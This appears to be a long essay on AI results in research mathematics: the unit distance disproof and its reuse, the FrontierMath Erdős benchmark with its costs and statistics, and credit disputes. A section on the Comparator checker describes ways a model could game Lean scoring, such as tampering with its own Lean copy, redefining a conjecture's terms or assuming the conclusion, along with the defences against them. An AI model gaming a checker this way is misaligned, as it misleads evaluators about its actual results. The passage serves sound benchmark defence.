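The original proof, OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, shows that the exponent exceeds 1 by some fixed amount but does not give that amount. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton University then tightened every step and reached 1.014. Others treated his formula as an optimization problem, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) mentions a reported exponent of 1.0316. By early July the record was 1.0358, according to Tao's post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on his blog What's new. Sawin also showed that his version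 of the argument cannot give more than about 1.243, which is still below 4/3.

These exponents make very little difference for ordinary numbers of points. The table gives the number of pairs divided by the number of points, ignoring the constants that the proofs do not specify.

| Arrangement or bound | Pairs per point | At a million points |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | just under 1 | 1 |
| Square grid, nearest neighbours | about 2 | 2 |
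| Erdős's rescaled grid | n^(0.69/log log n) | 38 |
| Sawin's construction | n^0.014 | 1.2 |
| Record in July 2026 | n^0.0358 | 1.6 |
| Upper limit of 1984 | n^(1/3) | 100 |

On these formulas, the 1946 grid is far better at a million points, and Sawin's construction overtakes it only when n has about 10²¹ digits. His proof also doesn't produce sets as small as a million points. Its number fields contain i and the square roots of 13 different primes, so their degree is at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and his formula gives even the smallest set more than 10^27,000 points. Anyone who wanted many equal distances among a practical number of points would still use a grid.

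### What mathematicians valued

In the companion paper he wrote with colleagues, Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement because he believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem without solving it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

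Gowers first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the counterexample, a few hints might give an expert much of the proof: look for a counterexample, generalize the standard construction, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related result on distinct distances would need many more hints.

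Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new, and answered "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is much more relevant to such geometric problems than people had suspected. But it contained no powerful new geometric tool or unexpected structural result of the kind that proving the conjecture would probably have required. Litt found the result exciting in itself, but left others to judge its importance for geometry because the subject was far from his own field.

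Several mathematicians also explained why people had missed the counterexample. Sawin pointed out that every fixed number field gives the same growth as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that more complicated fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but considered this a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who wrote the companion paper could have found the counterexample themselves with similar effort, but that nobody had a reason to bring them together without the AI proof.

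A later experiment gives Wood's view some indirect support. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents, built on Google's public model Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach. Unlike the OpenAI team, the researchers already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem. Choosing a promising target may therefore have been a large part of the original achievement.

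### The sum-product conjecture and later uses

About a week after the announcement, four mathematicians used the idea to disprove another conjecture of Erdős, the sum-product conjecture. It concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from two members of a set, where a number may be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Regular spacing keeps the number of sums low, and repeated multiplication keeps the number of products low. According to the conjecture, a large set cannot have both few sums and few products. For a set of N numbers, at least one of the two totals should be close to N².

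Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets of N numbers that have at most N^(2 − c) distinct sums and at most N^(2 − c) distinct products, for a fixed c above zero. They took a box of algebraic integers in a number field and multiplied its members by units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. The similar construction in one dimension, an interval times a short geometric progression, saves only a logarithmic factor. In a field of high degree, each dimension adds a saving, as in the unit distance proof. The gain is tiny here too, since a rough calculation gives a c of about 0.00000087.

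Bloom and colleagues said the OpenAI result inspired them to try fields of large degree. They discussed their ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one short lemma, but people produced almost everything else in the proof. This is strong evidence that the OpenAI result's technique is valuable, because specialists took an idea from an AI proof and used it to settle a different well-known question.

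The result does not cover the whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proves that the construction cannot produce counterexamples within any single number field. It therefore needs number fields of growing degree, and the method does not transfer directly to the whole numbers.

More uses followed over the next six months. In June, *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) took its main number-theoretic ingredient from Sawin's construction. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) used the number fields from the sum-product disproof in theoretical computer science, to study how much information separate parties must exchange to solve a problem. In November, *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces*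 (2026) used ideas from both disproofs in harmonic analysis, the study of functions as combinations of waves.

The mathematician Cosmin Pohoata had meanwhile used the towers to find a counterexample in the Elekes–Rónyai problem. That work led to *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026), a joint paper that began when one of its authors, working separately with ChatGPT, combined the towers with a new combinatorial method. The result was a set of n points in which even subsets with somewhat fewer than √n points must contain a repeated distance.

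Pohoata (2026), in *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, also used fields of high degree, but in another way. The problem is to place n points in a square, and draw a line through each, so that every point is as far as possible from all the other lines. Earlier work had shown that the smallest of these distances cannot be much more than n^(−2/3), but the best known arrangement achieved only about n^(−0.81). Pohoata settled the exponent by finding arrangements that bring it as close to −2/3 as one likes. His construction fixes the field before the number of points grows and needs no infinite tower, so it shows the influence of the general idea more than reuse of the AI proof. Researchers had hoped to lower the upper limit as a possible route to better results on other problems, and Pohoata's result closes that route.

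This record supports the claim about the technique, but its reuse has been narrow so far. Pohoata contributed to three of these results, Bloom and Sawin wrote the sum-product paper with two colleagues, and most of the applications are constructions or counterexamples. In the companion paper, Sawin described serious obstacles to extending the approach to the distinct distances problem and to unit distances in three dimensions. The technique also has not lowered the upper limit of n^(4/3). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) presents an unfinished attempt, published because the disproof had revived interest, and does not improve the limit.

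### Known tools and new ideas

Some mathematicians, and OpenAI itself, were cautious about how original the proof was. Alon and colleagues traced its crucial ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built infinite towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, and other researchers had used such towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

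Tao's post on What's new makes the step from Erdős's grid to OpenAI's construction look even smaller. Someone using Anthropic's Mythos model later found an intermediate construction that beats the grid by less than OpenAI's does but needs only i and the square roots of ordinary primes, with no class field towers. Tao suggested that people or an AI could easily have found this version first and then improved it to the OpenAI result.

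But mathematicians often value work that combines known tools. Litt compared the disproof with Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both settled well-known questions with short, clever arguments. Wood pointed out that ideas from one field are often powerful in another. The disproof also contained a new idea, which the companion paper identifies as the growing degree. Codes and sphere packings naturally involve many dimensions, whereas the unit distance problem concerns only two. Shankar called the idea original and ingenious, and he thought the argument a very "human" proof.

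This reply is convincing for the technique claim. A method is valuable if it solves further problems, wherever its parts came from, and this one has done so. The objection matters more for the measurement claim. Success at combining known tools shows that a model can search a very large literature and persist with unpromising constructions, but it is weaker evidence that a model can solve problems that need a new theory. Litt noted that in algebraic geometry, his own area, clever arguments rarely settle well-known problems without new theory, and that AI had so far had minimal impact there.

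Recombination also raises a question of credit. Wood found that the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related works. Readers would assume that a person who left them out did not know them, but a language model has in some sense read them all. Victor Wang, another of the companion paper's authors, asked whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI company to build a headline result on work they had made freely available.

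Later AI results do contain new techniques. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of related papers that OpenAI released in October, choosing those on prominent problems. Many applied an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting. For example, a paper on Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra, used a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least a fixed amount. Others introduced constructions for which Xie found no precedent. Xie has already reused one of these, a lemma about simple logical circuits, to extend OpenAI's result from circuits with three layers to those with any fixed number.

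The survey found no new foundational theory and no new conjecture. Xie mentions motives and perfectoid spaces as a standard for such a theory. Both frameworks changed how mathematicians approach large parts of geometry and number theory. These judgements are provisional because Claude Fable 5.1 did the initial reading and the comparison with earlier literature, and it did not run a fresh search for every paper. The sample also consists of attempts to settle questions that people had already posed, and such attempts offer little reason to build a theory for its own sake. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions too, but solutions to existing problems are a poor test of that.

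## FrontierMath Erdős: a controlled test on 68 harder open problems

When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it did not say how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős so that outsiders could count a model's failures as well as its successes. It has 68 open conjectures from Bloom's website, and every model gets one attempt at each with the same budget. Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

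The rules address the faults in company announcements. Since the list is fixed and the results cover all of it, readers can count the failures. A published spending limit shows what a solution costs. No mathematician guides the model, and the software it works in is public. All models are tested on the same problems, so their scores are comparable. Using open problems reduces the remaining fault, contamination, but doesn't remove it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that even a famous problem can need only a small change to a known method, and that experts may take a while to recognise this.

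### How Bloom chose the problems

Bloom picked the 68 problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 then open on his site. He included a problem only if a proof or disproof by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. He names the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183 as famous problems that AI had solved.

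Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective", and it leans towards his interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}. A single insight that settled all seven would raise a model's score by ten percentage points, though Bloom would be surprised if one did.

As with the full website, the unit of counting matters. The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems. One of these, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. The benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number, so a model that proved one could immediately disprove the other two and score three points for one discovery.

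### Problem 1 as an example

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left. He dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He offered $500 for an answer, according to Hasratyan and Ruszinkó's *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (2026).

The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has 16 subsets, counting the empty one. Their sums are 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21, and no two are the same. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} also have 16 different subset sums, but their largest member is 8. Erdős asked how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subset sums all differ.

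The 2^n different sums all have to fit between 0 and n × N, so N must be at least about 2^n/n. Most of the sums also lie near the middle of that range, and Erdős and Leo Moser used this to raise the lower bound to about 2^n/√n. Erdős made the stronger conjecture that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

For {3, 5, 6, 7} the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44. *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* (Notik, 2026) gives the smallest possible N as 84 for eight numbers and 309 for ten, or fractions of about 0.33 and 0.30. Tom Bohman constructed larger sets in the 1990s that brought the fraction down to 0.22002. If Erdős was right, the fraction can never fall below some fixed positive number.

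GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such level. For any fraction, however small, some set has an N below that fraction of 2^n. The proof constructs square tables of fractions (matrices) whose determinants shrink towards zero, then builds the sets from them. It does not show how large the sets must be. The known lower limits imply that a set with N below a thousandth of 2^n would need more than 600,000 members.

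Bloom found the proof easier to understand after restating it in terms of lattices. Notik reports that Toledo then used this version to find an explicit set of 1,701 numbers with a fraction of 0.217967. That fraction is only about 1 per cent below Bohman's, but it shows that people could extend the argument within weeks.

### Lean statements and the checker

To score a point, a model must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. For problem 1, the statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1* is that there is a constant C > 0 such that C × 2^n < N for every set of this kind, provided that N is not zero. Without the last condition, the empty set would be a counterexample, because n and N could both be zero and C would then have to be less than zero.

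Fifty of the 68 statements come from DeepMind's public collection. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom checked that each expressed the intended question. Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, so they were also looking for outside reviewers when they launched the benchmark.

Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs, but a model with full control of its own computer might find a way around the kernel. The benchmark therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The model and Comparator run in separate sealed environments without network access. Only the text of the model's proof passes between them, so tampering with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib doesn't help the model.

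A model could also prove a statement that only resembles the conjecture. Comparator therefore requires the statement and every definition it uses to match a trusted copy exactly. Otherwise, a model could redefine "sum-distinct set" so that no set qualified, which would make problem 1 trivially true.

Comparator also rejects a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom or leaves a "sorry" in place. Some Lean commands skip the kernel or run other code while the file compiles, so Comparator compiles the submission under tight restrictions and then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users still have to trust the kernel, the original statement, Comparator and its isolation from the model.

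### What the solutions cost

Each attempt ended when the model solved the problem, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The model could run programs, use computer algebra and delegate work to copies of itself. It had no internet access, but it had 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) ran out of budget on every attempt.

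At $300 for each of the 66 failures, plus the cost of the two successes, the run comes to about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solution. The actual cost was higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572, which puts the run at about $37,000.

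Astra also used the extra money to disprove problem 1, but the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. Including it would have raised Astra's score from 3 to 4 per cent. The correction isn't perfect, because the remaining budget Astra could see was too high, and it might have worked differently with the true figure.

The evaluators then had Astra make many more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once across these attempts and the main run.

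| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. Nearly all of the money went on failed attempts. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, between two and five at each, and solved none. It might still be able to solve some of them, since a model that solves a problem one time in three will fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time. But if Astra had a one-in-three chance on each attempt at many of the 56, it would almost certainly have solved at least one.

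### What two successes out of 68 can show

Two successes in 68 problems give only a very rough estimate of Astra's success rate. If the problems were a random sample from a large pool of equally worthy ones, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on that pool would run from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.4 per cent would solve two or more of 68 only about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would solve two or fewer about as rarely.

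The same calculation for a model that solved none gives an interval from 0 to about 5 per cent, which includes Astra's 3 per cent. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, both solutions would come from the same model about half the time. A single run therefore can't show that a model scoring 3 per cent is better than one scoring zero.

Repeated attempts at one problem are more informative. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, which gives an exact confidence interval of 54 to 100 per cent for its success rate. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding six times in a row. The other four models each tried problem 74 once and failed. If all five models had been equally likely to solve it, the four failures in ten attempts would have fallen on the other models' four attempts only one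 time in 210. The set-ups varied, but all six of Astra's solutions cost less than $300, so larger budgets do not explain the difference.

The repeats also suggest that Astra's score on this list is fairly stable. Every success on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every success on the other three cost more, so Astra would probably solve two problems again in a second run under the same limit. The wide interval mainly reflects uncertainty about how Astra would do on other problems of this standard.

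### What the other four solutions contain

Problem 74 is about graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, joined by edges. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The problem concerns infinite graphs in which every part with n vertices can be made bipartite by removing a few edges, with a limit on removals that grows with n. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the limit grows.

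Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colours are always enough. Roughly, the proof removes edges in stages, making the shortest cycles with an odd number of edges longer, until the graph is bipartite. It then uses two colours for that graph and puts the edges back stage by stage, tightly controlling where the third colour appears. The argument seems to work when the permitted number of removals is about log n/log log n, which is only about five for a million vertices. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments among Astra's six solutions.

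Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n whole numbers. For example, the set {1, 2, 7} gives the sums 3, 8 and 9, whose only prime factors are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log n. Astra's best proof raises the lower bound to a constant times √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14, while √n is 1,000. The proof is short and, like two others Astra found with weaker bounds, uses only elementary methods.

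Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, has drawn the most follow-up work. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and a vertex's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in the 1960s that if the average degree of a graph is more than k − 2, the graph contains every tree with k vertices. The limit can't be lower. For example, when k = 4 the limit is 2, and a graph made of separate triangles has average degree 2 but contains no tree with four vertices.

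*A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (Riordan and Scott, 2026) simplifies Astra's proof. The simplified proof puts the vertices in random order and uses the edges from the first vertex. For a given tree with a marked root, one of these edges "jumps" if a copy of the tree, rooted at the first vertex, fits entirely before the edge's other end in this order. When the tree is a single vertex, all of these edges jump, so the average number of jumping edges equals the average degree, d.

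Each vertex added to the tree lowers this average by at most 1. Suppose the new vertex becomes the root, with the old tree hanging from it. Swapping the two ends of a jumping edge turns it into an edge from the first vertex to the root of a copy of the old tree. All orderings are equally likely, so the average number of these edges is the same as before. If an ordering has several, the nearest one joins the first vertex to a copy of the old tree, which makes a copy of the new tree. All the others jump over that new copy, so only the nearest edge is lost. A second rearrangement handles trees that branch at the root.

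A tree with k − 1 vertices therefore has an average of at least d − (k − 2) jumping edges. When d > k − 2, this average is positive, so at least one ordering contains a jumping edge, which supplies the kth vertex.

Mathematicians had worked on this problem for about 60 years. *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), an illustrated guide to the proof, recounts that Reed and Stein had just proved it without AI for large graphs when the tree takes up at least a fixed share of the vertices. They had a version ready in June but posted it only after the announcement. Their paper, *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs* (2026), describes the result as "eclipsed by the AI proof", but they still expect their methods to help with related problems.

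Others quickly took up Astra's method. *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026) cites eight papers that explain, simplify or extend it, some of which include further proofs by Astra. Riordan and Scott adapted it with minor changes to graphs whose edges have directions, as Santos, Stein and Williams had done independently a few days earlier. Riordan and Scott also worked out exactly which graphs reach the limit without containing the tree. This is good evidence for the technique claim, although the method has so far been used only on close relatives of the original problem.

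Bloom considers problem 571 the hardest of the five. It concerns how many edges a graph with n vertices can have without containing a particular smaller graph. When the smaller graph is bipartite, this maximum often grows like a power of n, such as n^1.5 for a square. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction that is at least 1 and less than 2 occurs as the exponent for some bipartite graph. Many special cases were known, and Astra proved that every such fraction occurs. Bloom expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how the proof relates to earlier work.

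### OEIS Open, an easier list

A larger list gives more precise scores. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on the 492 conjectures about integer sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted. With up to $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30 per cent), GPT-5.5 solved 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.8 is about 26 to 34 per cent, far narrower relative to the score than Astra's interval on Bloom's list.

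However, few people may care about the answers. Gemini selected the conjectures from a larger collection and was instructed to avoid famous problems. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of the selected conjectures. For 47 per cent, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, which suggests that hardly anyone had worked on the question.

A model's success rate depends heavily on the list of problems. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random 100 of these conjectures and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43. In the same month, both scored zero on Bloom's list, even with a higher limit of $300.

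The cost per solution differs just as much. On the easier list, successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $10 on average. Even if every failed attempt used its full $50, each solution would cost less than $130 in total, compared with roughly $10,000 on Bloom's list. A tenfold increase in spending raises the share of problems solved on the easier list by about ten percentage points. Nobody has measured this effect systematically on Bloom's list. The five solutions from the additional attempts show only that some of its problems can be solved at a higher cost.

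### What the score leaves out

A failed attempt can mean that the model found no good approach, or that it found one but could not formalize it in Lean within the budget. A formalization can be far longer than the written proof. OpenAI's original proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, but according to Epoch AI a full formalization took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. A model that found such a proof during the test might well have scored nothing. The format therefore favours proofs that need little background, which probably helps explain why the two problems Astra solved within the limit have elementary proofs.

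The test also gives no credit for partial results. If a model showed that one of the conjectures implied a famous unsolved problem, many mathematicians would think there was little left to say about that conjecture, but the score would not change. Bloom's list does not represent mathematics as a whole, because Erdős worked mostly in areas where problems can be stated with few definitions, which also makes them easier to write in Lean.

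By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, 12 more than at launch. Many of the new solutions came from the release that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The total of 25 per cent includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it is not a model's score on the benchmark. OpenAI also chose which problems to try, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts their number at about 4,000.

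None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of these solutions. Epoch plans to drop the solved problems when it tests later models, which protects against contamination but also removes the problems that distinguish the current models. On the 51 conjectures left at the end of October, Astra's official score would be zero, the same as the other four models. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder, so a later model that scores 3 per cent on them may be considerably better than Astra was in September.

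Even a perfect score would not show that a model can do everything a research mathematician does, because the benchmark supplies the questions. Erdős was admired for his questions as much as for his theorems. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote on this point, describes his own research as looking for the simplest situation that mathematicians do not understand, and says problem-solving comes second. He also says that finding the statements of the crucial lemmas is often "much more difficult than proving them".

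The benchmark does test some of that second skill. The step-by-step proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture works only with a stronger statement about jumping edges, which Astra found without being given it. But Astra found it because it had a fixed target, which Bloom had already judged worth reaching based on decades of work by people who agreed.

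## Three other ways to grade research mathematics: program-checked problems, expert referees and known answers

Adamczewski and Bloom accept only Lean proofs in FrontierMath Erdős, but other evaluators don't use Lean. Some ask for a mathematical object that a short program can check. First Proof uses experts to referee written proofs, and older benchmarks use questions with known answers.

### A matrix that is hard to find and easy to check

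A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. This one has order 4, meaning four rows and four columns:

```
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
1   1  −1  −1
1  −1  −1   1
```

Multiplying the second and third rows position by position and adding the results gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. A total of zero means that the rows match in two positions and differ in the other two. The four rows form six pairs, and all six give zero, so the table passes.

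Mathematicians have long conjectured that such a matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Until August 2026, the smallest order for which nobody had found one was 668. A candidate of that order has 222,778 pairs of rows, and testing them all takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly. Trying every possible matrix is hopeless, because the number of ways to fill one in has more than 134,000 digits.

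Finding such a matrix is far harder than checking it. This suits a benchmark because nobody has to read an argument or trust the solver. But the solver only has to submit the matrix's 446,224 signs, without explaining how it found them, and one matrix settles only one case of the conjecture.

### Fifty problems in four tiers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of questions with this property. *FrontierMath*, which announced a 14-problem pilot in early 2026, reports that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each of the problems. By 31 July the collection had grown to 50 problems. *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the collection is meant to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results, which company announcements usually lack.

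Some of the problems ask for a single object, such as the matrix. Others ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test in full. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers too large for a search and for which nobody has a construction. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works for every whole number.

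Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed them. The question-and-answer page of Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of significance, with examples from the pilot.

| Tier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | A lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers |
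| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as typical output | A family of surfaces with any number of singular points |
| Major advance | A typical number theorist or graph theorist would make time to understand the outline | A polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | An algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number 1 |

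Failures on these problems are hard to interpret because some of the problems may have no solution. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. An object may also exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that very likely at least 10 per cent and probably less than 40 per cent are unsolvable as stated. That is between 5 and 20 out of 50, and nobody knows which ones. Litt concludes in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". Epoch AI tests new models four times on each problem but doesn't publish percentage scores.

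One of the doubtful cases amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. A disproof requires a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and mathematicians disagreed on whether one exists. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model constructed such spaces in December 2026.

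This benchmark also excludes most of mathematics because it requires a checkable object. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify, since a program could check a counterexample, but a proof would not. The benchmark therefore could not have recorded a success like the proof that AI produced in November 2026.

### Problems that Epoch withdrew

Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to the collection and had withdrawn five problems by mid-September 2026. Its reasons show how hard it is to judge a problem's importance, or to write a reliable check, before anyone has solved it.

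The first problem that Epoch credited AI with solving was about hypergraphs, which are like graphs except that an edge can join more than two vertices. Will Brian and Paul Larson posed it in a 2019 paper and failed to solve it in several attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the pair behind several solutions to Erdős problems, with getting the answer from GPT-5.4 Pro. Three other models then solved it at least some of the time in Epoch's own tests. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, and he planned to write this one up.

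On 31 July Epoch removed the problem because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum bar for notability. The conjecture dated from 2019, so it was too recent for the ten-year rule in the table, whoever solved it. But Epoch reached its verdict on notability only after several models had solved the problem, even though it had published significance ratings in advance partly to avoid changing its standards afterwards. In March it had already withdrawn another problem with an AI-generated solution, because it decided that no solution would be publishable on its own. A specialist's interest in a question is evidently a poor guide to how other mathematicians will rate it once they have the answer.

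Epoch removed two more problems on 31 July because their verifiers might not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was the knot problem from the top tier, which asked for an algorithm that decides whether any given knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that passing the string through itself once is enough to undo it. The other asked for a surface with many singular points. Epoch later dropped another problem, which asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough for the verifier to check. A model could have failed any of the three because of a flaw in the problem or its verifier.

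In its pilot announcement, Epoch AI warned that a verifier might also make the opposite error and accept an answer that lacks the conceptual advance the contributor had in mind. It also warned that a company might find an object by running a huge search instead of having a new idea. Litt has the same concern about problems whose goal is a new record, because people can tell only by reading the solution afterward whether the model did something new or just used more computing power. He expects human review to remain essential.

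Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but only OpenAI has so far. Epoch owns the benchmark and developed it independently, and the fees help pay the mathematicians who write the problems. Buyers must report any success to Epoch and the problem's contributor, but this condition does not cover failures. In June, Epoch also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. Outsiders therefore know which problems are on the list but cannot count the attempts behind each solution, which makes the benchmark less useful for calculating success rates.

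### Who solved the M23 problem

Bloom expected some solutions to come from people and AI working together, and these have been the hardest to classify. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose symmetries form exactly the Mathieu group M23, a collection of 10,200,960 ways to rearrange 23 objects. A polynomial's symmetries are the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For example, x² − 2 has two symmetries, leaving its roots √2 and −√2 in place and swapping them. M23 was the last sporadic simple group without such a polynomial. Sporadic simple groups are the ones that fit into none of the infinite families of simple groups.

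Huang and colleagues solved the problem in August 2026 with help from AI. One of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Another said people had made some of the most important decisions. At the time, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, so on 11 August it marked this one as solved by humans.

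The next day Epoch provisionally marked the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI. An Anthropic researcher had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch said it would change the label if the team reported that the people had contributed significantly to the main mathematical ideas. Both decisions relied heavily on the solvers' own accounts, which are a weak basis for measurement because an AI company benefits when its researchers credit the model, and mathematicians' careers depend on getting credit themselves.

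On 16 September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and relabelled several problems. It had previously counted such problems as human solutions. It now suggests counting them as AI solutions in any analysis with only two categories, so the number of AI solutions can rise without any new mathematics.

How credit is divided between mathematicians and the model matters most for what the result measures. If mathematicians chose the direction, the result does not show that the model could have reached it alone. Credit matters less for practical value, since Epoch uses the new label only for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

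### HorizonMath and answers that only look right

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a cheaper collection with public verifiers. AI agents searched the literature for candidate problems, and people refined the list. The March 2026 version described on the project page had 101 problems, and the current version has 113. Both include ten solved problems for calibration, so the number of open problems rose from 91 to 103.

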